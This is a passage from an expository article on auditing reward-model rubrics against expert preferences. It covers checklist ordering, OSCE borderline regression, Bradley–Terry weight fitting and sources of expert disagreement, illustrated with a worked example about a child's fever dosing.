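Their design is useful for an audit because the raters worked in pairs, so the researchers could compare one rater's first impression with both raters' performance ratings. In an audit, a second expert could re-score a sample of checklists. If the first expert's marks favour the chosen answer more than the second expert's do, the difference is a rough measure of the halo effect, although it also includes honest differences of opinion.

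Having a different expert fill in every checklist would keep the first expert's choice from influencing the marks, but then a conflict between the choice and the checklist might show only that two people disagree. In *JudgmentBench*, a lawyer's preference between two quality levels matched the majority of the other lawyers' preferences 66.2% of the time, though the lawyers generally read different versions of the documents. With that much variation, many conflicts would come from differences between the experts. Alternatively, the same expert could fill in the checklist after a delay. After a week, they may have forgotten which answer they chose, but they would have to read both answers again, and it isn't clear how long the delay should be.

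Randomising the order on a subsample shows how large the bias is, though it doesn't remove it. Some experts choose first and others fill in the checklist first, on the same pairs. The auditor should compare the choices under the two orders and, separately, the checklist marks. Comparing only the number of conflicts could mislead, because both orders probably reduce it, and two equal reductions would look like no effect. Suppose an outside expert has scored the answers beforehand, and seeing the rubric first cuts the share of experts who choose the lower-scoring answer from 20% to 10%. Detecting that drop with 80% probability takes about 200 judgements in each order.

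### The case for scoring the parts first

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony argue for the opposite order in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019). They designed their mediating assessments protocol for decisions such as whether to buy a company. The decision-makers name a few key attributes in advance, rate each separately on the evidence, and discuss the overall decision only when all the ratings are in. Kahneman said in an interview published by the NZ Herald that one of the protocol's essential purposes is "to delay intuition".

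They argue that people form overall impressions quickly, revise them slowly and then see the evidence as more consistent than it is. A clinician who likes the opening of answer A may read the rest of it charitably. If so, the choice reflects the opening more than the whole answer, and any disagreement between the choice and the checklist is weak evidence about the rubric.

Their main example comes from the Israeli Army. In 1956 Kahneman replaced interviewers' overall ratings of recruits with separate scores on six attributes, including sense of duty, energy and punctuality. The average of the six scores predicted later performance better than an intuitive rating from an unstructured interview. An intuitive rating given after the six scores was also useful, and combining that rating with the scores gave the best predictions.

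This is good evidence for collecting both kinds of judgement, but weaker evidence about which to collect first. The less accurate overall ratings came from unstructured interviews, so the gain may have come from asking better questions and not from delaying the overall rating. A fair test would keep the interview the same and change only when the interviewer gives that rating. The evidence from business is even weaker. Members of one venture capital firm credited the protocol with several better investments, but Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony acknowledge that measuring its effects will take years.

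The two orders also serve different purposes. An executive wants the best final decision, and going through the parts first makes them less likely to overlook something important. An auditor also wants to find out what the rubric leaves out, which requires a judgement made without it. Asking the clinician to choose again after the checklist serves both purposes. The first choice tests the rubric. The second is probably a better standard for the reward model because the checklist has drawn attention to the missing warning signs, unless the rubric has led the clinician to drop a sound objection. If the two choices often differ, the auditor should report the reward model's agreement with each.

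Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony also advise against fixed weights and suggest assessing make-or-break attributes first. In the fever audit, a dangerous dose would be make-or-break. If an answer scores 2/3 but the clinician rejects it because its dose could harm a child, the rubric's existing dose criterion has too little weight.

### Medical exams that use both judgements

In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students move between stations, each with a task such as taking a patient's history. At each station an examiner fills in a checklist and grades the performance as a whole. *The objective structured clinical examination in family medicine training* (2026), a review for South Africa, describes this usual order, with the checklist first. OSCEs show how the two judgements work together, but they don't test choosing the better performance before filling in the checklist.

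Many schools combine the two marks through borderline regression, which *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education* explains. For each station, the school fits a straight line that predicts the checklist score $y$ from the global grade $g$:

$$y = a + b\,g, \qquad \text{pass mark} = a + b\,g_{\text{borderline}}$$

Suppose a clear fail counts as 0 and a borderline performance as 1. If the line starts at 13 checklist points and rises by 3 points per grade, the pass mark is 13 + 3 = 16. The examiners' overall judgements determine this pass mark, and each student's checklist score is then compared with it. The method assumes the grades are evenly spaced, which *Is the assumption of equal distances between global assessment categories* (2022) questions.

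Pairwise choices can't establish a minimum acceptable checklist score. An auditor who wants one would also have to ask the experts to grade each answer, for instance as safe to send, borderline or unsafe.

The same line can also be used to test the checklist. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in checklist scores that the global grades account for, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect one. Pell, Fuller and colleagues (2010), in *How to measure the quality of the OSCE*, regard a value above 0.5 as reasonable. They studied a final-year exam at the University of Leeds with 241 students and 20 stations, four of which fell below that level.

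The lowest value, 0.404, came from a new patient safety station about handling a needlestick injury. Some students earned many checklist points but still got a clear fail from the examiner. The staff rewrote the checklist after finding that it rewarded students for going through the process and gave too little weight to safe decisions. Another weak station, at 0.452, had a long list of low-level criteria, which the staff grouped into fewer, broader ones. A fever audit with separate points for the amount of medicine, the interval and the daily maximum could likewise combine them into a single criterion, whether a parent could give the medicine safely from this answer alone. That criterion is closer to what a clinician cares about, but harder to check.

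A low $R^2$ can have other causes. At both of those stations, about 40% of the variation in scores was between groups of students who took the exam on different circuits, so inconsistent examiners may explain part of the mismatch. At another station that share was 46.5%, but $R^2$ was a reasonably good 0.573. Examiners there seem to have marked consistently within each group but more strictly in some groups than in others. Pell and colleagues therefore recommend reading several statistics together. They report that redesigned stations improved, but give no before-and-after figures.

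Too little variation in checklist scores can also lower $R^2$. Khan and Khan (2025), in *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, analysed 20 stations taken by 93 students in Saudi Arabia and found $R^2$ values from 0.35 to 0.87. The lowest came from a physical-examination station where the average checklist score was 98%, which left little variation for the grades to explain.

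Khan and Khan recommend letting the checklist decide who passes at stations where the checklist score and global grade agree poorly, and using the global grade for borderline students. Pell and colleagues would instead review the checklist. Their approach suits an audit better because the auditor is testing the rubric as well as the reward model.

A high $R^2$ can also mislead, because the checklist score and the global grade may agree without being independent evidence. Pell and colleagues warn that examiners who receive very detailed descriptions of each grade may translate the grade into a checklist score. Khan and Khan point out that a student's checklist performance may influence the global grade.

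Neither kind of mark is clearly more reliable. *Pass/fail decisions and standards* (Homer, 2022) analysed 442 sittings of an 18-station OSCE for overseas doctors who want to work in Britain's National Health Service. Differences between examiners accounted for 16% of the variation in total scores across several domains, but only 8% of the variation in global grades. However, the global grades had more unexplained variation, and the whole exam was less reliable with them (0.69) than with domain scores (0.75). Homer's domain scores are broader than yes-or-no checklist items, and exam reliability measures how consistently stations rank candidates, whereas an auditor needs to know whether two experts would judge the same answer alike.

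The amount of data is the hardest part to copy. All 241 students at a Leeds station were scored on the same checklist, but an auditor may use a rubric written for one prompt on only a handful of answers. With 241 answers, an $R^2$ of 0.49 has a 95% interval of about 0.40 to 0.58. With 20 answers, the interval is 0.14 to 0.76, which is too wide to show whether the rubric is faulty. The test is therefore practical only for criteria that recur across many prompts, such as listing the warning signs in every answer about a feverish child. For pairs, the auditor could track how often the expert chooses the higher-scoring answer and review the rubrics where this happens least.

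### Using a checklist only when the choice is uncertain

An auditor could save time by asking for a checklist only when the first choice is in doubt. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested this with eight language models as judges on a dataset of 885 pairs of answers. Each model judged a pair ten times without a checklist, five times in each order. If the less popular answer got at least a set number of votes, between one and five, the model answered a checklist of yes-or-no questions that GPT-4o had written and then gave a new verdict.

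The researchers tested six ways of writing checklists on eight models, for 48 combinations. Selective use brought a statistically significant improvement in 20 of them. The improvement was significant with all six methods for GPT-4o and Gemma-2-9B, but with none for four of the other models. Six of the eight models were least accurate with no checklist. Checklists therefore tended to help on these pairs, but some models did better when checklists were used only for the doubtful ones.

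Selective use brought no significant gain when the models scored single answers from 1 to 5. This may be partly because noise in the human scores made a real improvement hard to detect. Annotators agreed on more than 90% of the pairs, but the experts' scores for single answers correlated at only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones.

Furuhashi and colleagues also removed checklist items one at a time to see which ones lowered agreement with people. In checklists that had made agreement worse, about 40% of the items contributed to the drop, usually by a small amount. Yet when the researchers read 204 of the most harmful items, they judged 177 to be usable. An auditor shouldn't be quick to delete a criterion that conflicts with the experts' choices, because it may be a sound one that the experts neglected.

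The method would work differently with experts. A language model starts each judgement afresh, so its earlier votes can't influence the checklist, whereas a clinician remembers the choice. Ten votes from a model also cost little, while an audit might have three experts per pair. Three votes are a crude measure of doubt. If each expert has a 90% chance of choosing A, they will still split 27% of the time, and if each is equally likely to choose either answer, they will be unanimous 25% of the time. Asking experts how confident they are might work better.

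A bigger problem is that experts would never fill in a checklist after a confident choice. The clinician who firmly preferred A to C would not see the rubric, and the audit would miss the conflict that exposed the coverage gap. The auditor can avoid this by also requesting checklists for a random sample of the confident choices. Suppose experts are unsure about 300 of 1,000 pairs, and fill in checklists for all of those and for a random 140 of the other 700. If 14 of the 140 show a conflict, the best estimate is 70 conflicts among the 700. The true number could plausibly be about 40 to 110, but an audit that skipped the confident choices would have found none of them.

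## Estimating which criteria explain the experts' choices

A choice-then-checklist audit records a preference and a set of criterion verdicts for every pair of answers. By comparing many pairs, an auditor can infer which criteria decided the experts' choices, which a single preference doesn't show. If clinicians nearly always choose the answer with the correct dose, but choose almost at random when only the warning signs differ, the dose evidently matters more to them. A regression estimates how much each criterion affects the choices, and an auditor can run the same regression on the reward model's choices to see where the estimates differ.

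### From verdicts to predicted choices

The regression is a Bradley–Terry model in which a weighted sum of criterion verdicts replaces each answer's hidden score:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\sum_k w_k\,\big[s_k(A) - s_k(B)\big]\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$s_k(A)$ is the verdict on criterion $k$ for answer A, 1 if A meets it and 0 if not, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. The auditor already has the verdicts and the choices, and logistic regression finds the weights that make those choices most probable. Criteria on which the two answers tie add nothing to the sum.

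The table gives invented weights for the fever audit, fitted once to the clinicians' choices and once to the reward model's.

| Criterion | A minus B | A minus C | Experts' weight | Reward model's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose | +1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Lists the warning signs | −1 | −1 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Says where to seek care | +1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

A weight of 1.5 means that if two answers differ only in the dose, clinicians choose the one with the correct dose 82% of the time. When A is compared with B, the experts' sum is 1.5 − 0.4 + 1.2 = 2.3, which gives A a 91% chance of being chosen. The reward model's sum is 0.6 − 1.1 + 0.2 = −0.3, which gives A only a 43% chance. The reward model scores B higher because it puts so much weight on the warning signs.

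The estimates are useful only if the verdicts on each criterion are accurate. In the code study by Li and colleagues, letting a language model weight the separately scored criteria raised agreement with people only from 47.5% to 49.6%, a much smaller gain than from judging the programs side by side. An auditor can also compare A and B directly on each criterion, replacing $s_k(A) - s_k(B)$ with a verdict of +1, 0 or −1.

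### What the residuals reveal

A residual is 1 if the expert chose A and 0 otherwise, minus the probability the regression predicted for A. A single residual means little, because people are never fully predictable. But if the rubric covers what matters to the experts, the residuals should average about zero in any large group of similar pairs.

Answers A and C differ only on the warning signs, so the experts' sum is −0.4 and the predicted chance of choosing A is 40%. Suppose the audit contains 100 pairs like this one, in which the answer with full marks makes its referral hard to find, and clinicians choose the other answer in 75 of them. The average residual is 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35, and chance alone would rarely move it more than 0.10 from zero, so something outside the rubric is influencing the clinicians. If the auditor added a criterion for whether a parent can find the referral quickly,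 it would need a weight of about 1.5 to account for these choices, the same as the dose criterion. The auditor would still have to check that the pattern recurs in new pairs before trusting the added criterion.

A coverage gap doesn't always show up in the residuals. If the warning signs differed only in pairs like A and C, the regression could fit the clinicians' choices with no residuals by giving the warning signs a weight of −1.1, wrongly implying that clinicians disliked them. The audit therefore needs other pairs in which the warning signs differ and the layout doesn't. Forbidding negative weights also helps, as *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *EcomWriteBench* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) do.

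Sun and colleagues look for missing criteria in the pairs that their weights rank wrongly or only just correctly. A language model compares the two answers in each of these pairs and proposes criteria that would separate them, and the researchers then refit the weights. They trained the system on about 36,600 existing preferences, with a language model supplying all the verdicts. On *RubricBench*, it chose the preferred answer 82.8% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the same judge with rubrics it wrote itself and 83.1% with human rubrics. The method also changes how criteria are written and selected, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the badly predicted pairs, but the result suggests that these pairs are useful for finding missing criteria.

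Large residuals can also come from bad records. *Autorubric* (2026) used least squares to estimate how many points each criterion was worth in students' marks. The criteria accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in marks on three questions, but only 54% on a fourth. On that question, graders had adjusted many marks by hand and had given 13 other students full marks on an overall judgement without ticking any criteria, a gap in the records that a new criterion would not have fixed.

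### Comparing the experts' weights with the reward model's

The auditor has to estimate the reward model's weights slightly differently. A reward model makes the same choice every time, and if its choices follow the criteria exactly, logistic regression has no finite solution because larger weights always fit better. The auditor can avoid this by using the reward model's scores instead of its choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score difference $r(A) - r(B)$ plays the same role as the weighted sum, so the auditor can regress it on the differences in verdicts using ordinary least squares.

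All the weights also get smaller when clinicians often contradict each other, so it is safer to compare each criterion's share of the total. In the fever audit, the experts give 48% of their weight to the dose, 13% to the warning signs and 39% to where to seek care. The reward model gives 32%, 58% and 11%. It gives too much weight to the warning signs and too little to the other two, especially where to seek care.

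*JudgeProfile* (2026) comes close to this comparison, but it studies language models as judges instead of a reward model. It fits one set of weights for 87 attributes of an answer to each judge's choices and another to reference preferences. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to being correct, and Gemma-3-27B gave more to empathy than to correctness. *JudgeProfile* compares the two sets of weights by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the weights are in the same proportions. The small judge Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.59, and the invented weights in the fever audit would score 0.63.

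Some of that judge's errors came from how it combined the attributes. When the researchers kept its verdicts on six attributes and changed only the weights, its accuracy rose from 63.8% to 68.6%. Adding a rubric of the same six attributes to its prompt raised accuracy only to 66.8%. An auditor who found the same in a reward model would know that the model could recognise a correct dose but gave it too little weight.

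Weights also depend on the data. *JudgeProfile* found that preferred answers tended to be wordier in one reference dataset and less wordy in another. An auditor should therefore fit weights for the experts and the reward model to the same pairs. Researchers do not seem to have tried this yet with domain experts and a reward model that outputs a single score.

### How well fitted weights predict practitioners' choices

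Liang and colleagues provide the best evidence that weights fitted to specialists' preferences are useful. Retail practitioners chose between pairs of answers to 69 online retail writing tasks, such as product descriptions and replies to customers. Three language models scored each answer from 0 to 10 on the relevant criteria from a shared list of 37. The researchers then looked for weights that scored the preferred answer higher by a set margin, and tested them on held-out prompts.

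| Scoring method | Agreement with practitioners |
|---|---|
| One overall score from the language models | 78.5% |
| Criteria with equal weights | 82.5% |
| One set of fitted weights for all tasks | 85.2% |
| Separate weights for each category of task | 87.1% |
| Separate weights for each task | 89.0% |

These figures are probably higher than an audit would produce. The researchers kept only pairs on which the practitioners were unanimous, and they used the held-back prompts both to choose some of the settings and to measure agreement. The gain from fitting is more convincing than the absolute figures, because every row is based on the same pairs.

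Weights matter less for ranking models than for auditing individual pairs. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how language models respond to people in crisis, uses weights set by clinicians. Replacing them with equal weights produced almost the same ranking (a correlation of 0.996), and no model moved more than two places. Many of the differences that weights make cancel out in a ranking, as the disagreements between experts and crowdworkers did in Jha's study.

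### Too few pairs and overlapping criteria

A pair provides information about a criterion only if one answer meets it and the other doesn't. If 85% of answers meet a criterion, this is true of about a quarter of random pairs, so 200 pairs include only about 50 useful ones. If experts choose the answer that meets the criterion in about 70% of those, the 95% interval for its weight extends about 0.6 in each direction. An interval that wide around the experts' weight of 0.4 on the warning signs would include zero. With 1,000 pairs, the margin shrinks to just under 0.3.

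The problem is worse for rubrics written for a single prompt, whose criteria may never appear again. Liang and colleagues' shared list of criteria is one solution, because preferences from one task can then inform the weights for another. They fit weights to all the tasks together, then to each category, then to each task, and at each step they penalize moving away from the previous weights, with a term such as $\mu\,\lVert w_{\text{task}} - w_{\text{category}}\rVert^2$. A task's weights therefore stay close to its category's when it has few pairs and can move further away when it has many. Even on tasks whose preferences they had left out entirely, the general weights scored 84.6%, compared with 82.6% for equal weights.

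Experts could also say directly which criteria matter more. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) derives weights by comparing criteria two at a time. A language model made the comparisons, and the resulting weights predicted preferences up to 5.79% better than equal weights. The paper suggests using experts' comparisons in fields such as healthcare. An expert would need to make 190 comparisons for a rubric with 20 criteria, but only once. People's choices can differ from what they say they value, so an auditor might use the stated weights as the starting point in Liang and colleagues' penalty and adjust them to fit the experts' choices.

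Another difficulty is that criteria that tend to go together are hard to weight separately. If every answer that gave the correct dose also said where to seek care, the clinicians' choices would show only that the two weights add up to 2.7. A split of 1.5 and 1.2 would fit no better than 2.7 and 0. Partial overlap widens the intervals. If the differences on two criteria correlate at $r$, the standard error of each weight grows by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is 1.25 at a correlation of 0.6 and 2.3 at 0.9. The overlap may come from the experts as well as the answers. *SurveyLens*, for example, suggests that a survey's headings may have influenced judgements of its content.

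Sun and colleagues discourage their system from using near-duplicate criteria for the same prompt. An auditor can also merge such criteria, or write pairs of answers that differ on one criterion but not the other. If two answers differ only in the referral, no other criterion in the rubric can explain the experts' choice.

### Length as a hidden criterion

Length needs particular attention because about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage in *JudgmentBench* was associated with length. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was the feature most strongly associated with how people rated AI answers, although the accompanying survey of their priorities had not asked about it. If experts like long answers, and answers with warning signs are longer, the regression will attribute some of the effect of length to the warning signs.

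The usual remedy is to add the difference in length to the regression as another term, but this can also remove some of the effect of useful content. In *DistressBench*, longer replies to the same task tended to score higher on the clinicians' rubrics (a correlation of 0.43), and a model tended to score higher on the attempts where it wrote more (0.26). But the clinicians wanted replies to include things such as a crisis line and a safety plan, which take up words. Warning signs in an answer about fever also add length. The auditor can fit the weights with and without length and, if the weight on the warning signs changes a lot, ask for new comparisons between answers of equal length.

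*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* also shows how little fitted weights may explain. Weights estimated from the first turn of each conversation correctly predicted only 54.8% of 17,908 later choices between two answers from the same model. Such choices are hard to predict because two answers from one model are often much alike. The features were also general, such as relevance and coherence, and specialist criteria ought to do better. Still, an auditor should report how well the weights predict choices that were not used to fit them, because weights that predict almost nothing do not explain the experts' choices.

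### Criteria that act as vetoes

A weighted sum lets strengths make up for any weakness. For example, one answer might list the warning signs and say where to seek care but give the wrong dose, while another gives only the correct dose. With the experts' weights, the regression predicts that clinicians will choose the second answer only 48% of the time. If the wrong dose could harm a child, they would surely choose the second answer nearly always. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes a simple check for rubrics, which measures how much of the score an answer keeps after failing one criterion that an expert panel considers essential. Here the answer with the wrong dose would keep 52%.

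Real evaluators' overall ratings depart from a weighted sum of their criterion scores. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, analysed 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, each with three criterion scores and an overall rating. Raising one criterion score by a point added about 0.4 points to the overall rating when the other scores were low, but about 1.2 when they were high. A weighted sum predicted new ratings less accurately than every more flexible model they tried.

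They also prove that a weighted sum can get the order of importance backwards. Their proof concerns overall scores, but a similar problem can arise with pairs. Suppose clinicians consider an answer useless unless it has both the correct dose and the referral. When two answers differ on one of these, the clinicians choose the better answer 95% of the time if both answers have the other, and 50% of the time if neither does. In 120 pairs, the answers differ only in the dose, and both have the referral in 30 of them. In another 120, they differ only in the referral, and both have the correct dose in 90. The regression gives the dose a weight of 0.46 and the referral 1.64, although the clinicians treat them alike, because both answers meet the other criterion in more of the referral pairs.

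A weighted sum can predict experts' ratings well and still misrepresent what they care about. On 332,349 hotel reviews, Kitch and Shah's more flexible method reduced the squared error in predicting guests' overall ratings by only 12% compared with a weighted sum, but it reduced the estimated error in the underlying preferences by 69%. The first figure is much smaller because most of the prediction error was noise that no method could remove.

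The flexible method assumes only that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall rating, but its advantage over a weighted sum is small without plenty of data. In simulations where the weakest criterion determined the outcome, the weighted sum's error was 1.2 times the flexible method's with 50 evaluations and more than 13 times with 1,000. A small audit can reasonably start with a weighted sum, then check the residuals among answers that fail a safety criterion. If experts reject those answers far more often than predicted, the auditor can treat the criterion as a veto and fit the weights to the remaining pairs. Rare vetoes are easy to miss, however. Sun and colleagues' learned criteria fell furthest short of human rubrics on safety, at 83.8% against 92.5%.

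With enough data, an auditor can skip the weights and compare predicted ratings directly. Kitch and Shah did this for human and machine reviewers of the same conference papers. Given the same criterion scores, GPT-4o's overall ratings typically differed from the human reviewers' by about 1 point out of 10, and Llama 3.1's by about 2.3.

### Using ratings to fix the scale

Preferences alone can't show which answers are good enough, so *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* combines them with ratings. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts and 50 paintings in each of three categories. They rated every painting from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, then compared pairs on the same dimensions, giving 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons. Agreement between experts, measured by Kendall's W from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for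 the ratings. It was still higher for the comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgements, but the experts always rated first, so familiarity with the paintings may have increased their agreement on the comparisons.

The researchers gave each kind of judgement a separate job. They took the paintings on whose ratings the experts agreed most, up to two each at levels 2, 3 and 4, and used them as anchors. They then scored all the paintings from the comparisons with Elo, the system used to rate chess players, in which the winner takes points from the loser and takes more for an upset. After every pass through the comparisons, they moved each anchor 15% of the way back towards the position that its rating implied. Finally, they converted each Elo score $q$ to the five-point scale with a curve fitted to the anchors:

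$$\hat{s} = 1 + 4\,\sigma(aq + b)$$

As a check, they repeated the process with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties. The two methods ranked the paintings almost identically (a correlation of 0.995), and their scores differed by an average of 0.16 points, or 0.28 without the anchors. Because both methods used the same comparisons, anchors and curve, their agreement shows that the choice of formula hardly matters, but not that the scores are right.

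Clinicians in an audit might rate a few dozen answers from "unsafe" to "safe to send", and the auditor could use those they agree on as anchors for placing all the others. The audit would still need the checklist. The experts rated broad dimensions such as composition, and a 3 for composition doesn't identify what is wrong, whereas a missed criterion does.

Keeping the two jobs separate also avoids treating ratings and preferences as interchangeable. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) describes annotators whose ratings of two answers conflicted with their choice between them. They mostly explained what was good about each answer when rating, but noticed differences when comparing, such as one answer sounding slightly unnatural. An auditor who pooled both kinds of judgement would hide these conflicts.

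### Item response models

Item response theory, which exam boards use to score candidates who have answered different questions, offers another way to combine the formats. It treats each answer as a candidate and each criterion as a question:

$$P(\text{answer } i \text{ meets criterion } k) = \sigma\big(\gamma_k(\theta_i - \beta_k)\big)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of the answer. The difficulty $\beta_k$ is the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion, and the discrimination $\gamma_k$ is how steeply that chance rises with quality.

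Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, applied this to documents found by search engines. A language model compared the documents for each query, which gave them Bradley–Terry scores, and checked each document against five yes-or-no criteria, from being on topic to covering the topic in depth. The researchers then shifted and stretched the scores for each query until they fitted the verdicts:

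$$\theta_i = \tau\,s_i + \alpha$$

Here $s_i$ is the Bradley–Terry score, and $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are specific to the query. The comparisons alone determine the order of documents within a query, and the criteria determine how those documents rate against documents for other queries. This raised the correlation between a query's average score and the average grade from human annotators from 0.538 to 0.795. In an audit, the same method could show whether a reward model's mistakes were in ranking two good answers or two dangerous ones.

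Because the criteria can't change the order, a coverage gap appears as an unlikely verdict on a criterion instead of an unlikely choice. If clinicians prefer A to C, A gets the higher quality, so the auditor would look for a criterion that A unexpectedly missed and C met.

A criterion can discriminate well between good and poor answers without being important. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, distinguish how many points a criterion should be worth from how much its verdict reveals about quality. A tidy layout might be a good sign of a careful answer and still matter far less than the dose. A language model they trained with rewards from an item response model met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than one trained on ordinary rubric points.

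Both models assume that a single quality lies behind all the criteria and that the verdicts are otherwise independent. This assumption suited Schmidt and colleagues' criteria, which are successive degrees of relevance. The verdicts correlated at 0.60 on average, but only at 0.12 after the researchers controlled for quality. The assumption held less well for Yazdani and colleagues' rubrics, which are more like those in an expert audit. When they predicted whether an answer would meet a criterion from its other verdicts, they ranked an answer that met it above one that didn't only 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) recommends testing for leftover dependence between criteria and allowing for several qualities if any remains, though it did not complete those tests on its own data. The regression is the safer starting point for the fever audit because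 it gives each criterion its own weight, and a correct dose and a visible referral have little to do with each other.

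## Deciding what a disagreement means

The choice between answers A and C in the fever audit can produce three disagreements at once. One clinician prefers A, which leaves out the warning signs, while another prefers C, which buries the referral. The rubric gives C full marks and the reward model scores C higher, so both conflict with the first clinician's choice. If the auditor added a criterion after every such conflict, the rubric would fill up with criteria that reflect individual tastes and simple mistakes.

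The auditor should look at the disagreement between the clinicians first, because the other two comparisons treat the experts' verdict as the standard.

### When experts disagree with each other

Some disagreement is noise, meaning that the same expert would choose differently on another day. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They were not domain experts, but the figure shows how much noise alone could matter. Suppose people pick the answer they really prefer with probability $q$, and ignore ties. They then repeat their own choice with probability

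$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

which is 68% when $q$ is 80%. Two people with identical preferences and this much noise would also agree with each other only 68% of the time. An auditor who sees 68% agreement between two clinicians therefore can't tell whether their opinions differ at all, unless some clinicians judge the same pairs twice.

A reversed choice is weak evidence for either answer. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined 44 cases in which people gave identical content very different scores on different occasions. It attributed about nine in ten of these cases to people having no real opinion or forming one as they answered.

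*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) is the largest study of experts applying a rubric. It analyses 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer checked against one criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They said "met" 77% of the time, and at that rate two physicians marking at random would disagree on about 35%.

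Differences in overall strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. Physicians disagreed at similar rates across criteria, so a few badly worded criteria can't have caused most of the disagreements.

The 2.4% doesn't show that physicians share the same professional values. A physician who is strict about emergencies but relaxed about reassurance may be no stricter than average overall, and that difference in values would count toward the 81.8% instead. Noise would also count toward the 81.8%, and the data can't separate it from differences in values because no physician graded the same case twice.

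Missing information had a clearer effect. Other physicians had already labelled many of the prompts by type of uncertainty. The graders split on 28.0% of cases where the prompt lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.4% where the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. In the fever audit, two clinicians might disagree about whether a dose is correct because the parent never gave the child's weight. The auditor should add the weight to the prompt and leave the rubric unchanged. Adding missing information won't remove most splits, since the labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Prompts with missing context may also differ from the others in ways that affect disagreement.

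*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) gives the clearest example of disagreement caused by differing professional values. Three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 machine-written answers about mental health on eight factors. Their intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between answers, was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually want as a minimum. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Through interviews, the researchers traced the disagreements to different clinical frameworks. They suspect that the psychiatrists tolerated different levels of risk and had different views on how directive a model should be.

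Clinicians don't always disagree this much about suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians used a rubric written specifically for how chatbots detect and respond to suicide risk, and they agreed most of the time. The narrower rubric may have left less room for general views about good care, but the two studies also used different material.

Agreement also depends on what the experts are judging. *MATRI* (2026), which tested a maternal-health assistant, measured expert agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.45 on correctness but only 0.14 on communication quality. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians' agreement averaged 0.61 on whether answers were correct, but a similar measure gave only 0.21 for how difficult the questions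 were. The complaint about answer C concerns communication, so clinicians will probably disagree about it more often than about the dose.

Many disagreements are also milder than they look. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), physicians marked whether each option in a clinical case promoted a given value, violated it or was neutral. They agreed only 59% of the time, but just 17% of the disagreements were between "promotes" and "violates". In the rest, one physician chose "neutral". An audit that lets experts call a tie can likewise separate opposite preferences from milder disagreements, in which one clinician prefers A and another sees no difference.

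### When an expert's choice conflicts with the rubric

If most clinicians prefer A to C even though C has the higher score, the records from a choice-then-checklist audit help narrow down the cause.

| Cause | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The clinician chooses differently when the pair comes back | Give the conflict little weight |
| Oversight | The clinician switches to the other answer after filling in the checklist | Record both choices and keep the rubric |
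| Misapplied criterion | A second clinician gives a different mark, and the first accepts the correction | Correct the mark |
| Badly worded criterion | Clinicians give different marks on many answers and explain the criterion differently | Rewrite the criterion |
| Wrong weight | Clinicians agree on the marks, and the reason for the choice is already a criterion | Change the weight |
| Missing criterion | Clinicians agree on the marks, but no criterion covers the reason | Test whether the pattern recurs, then add a criterion |
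| Differing values | Clinicians repeat their own choices and give opposing reasons | Record the split |

The marks alone can sometimes rule out a wrong weight as the cause of a disagreement. C meets every criterion that A meets, plus one more, so no set of positive weights could put A ahead. If the marks are right and the clinicians stand by their choice, the marks don't capture the reason for it. Weights could explain the conflict only if each answer met a criterion that the other failed.

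Wrong weights seem fairly common. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics tended to give more points to the less essential criteria. However, a panel of simulated experts judged what was essential, so real specialists might defend some of those weights.

The same paper counts a criterion as missing only if nothing in the rubric lets a grader assess the requirement at all. If the fever rubric already said "the referral is clear" and clinicians disagreed about what counts as clear, the criterion would be vague, and the auditor should define the term instead of adding another criterion. Reading the rubric alone is a poor way to tell which problem it has. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.8 a mixture of sound and deliberately damaged rubrics, it recognised only 18% of the sound ones.

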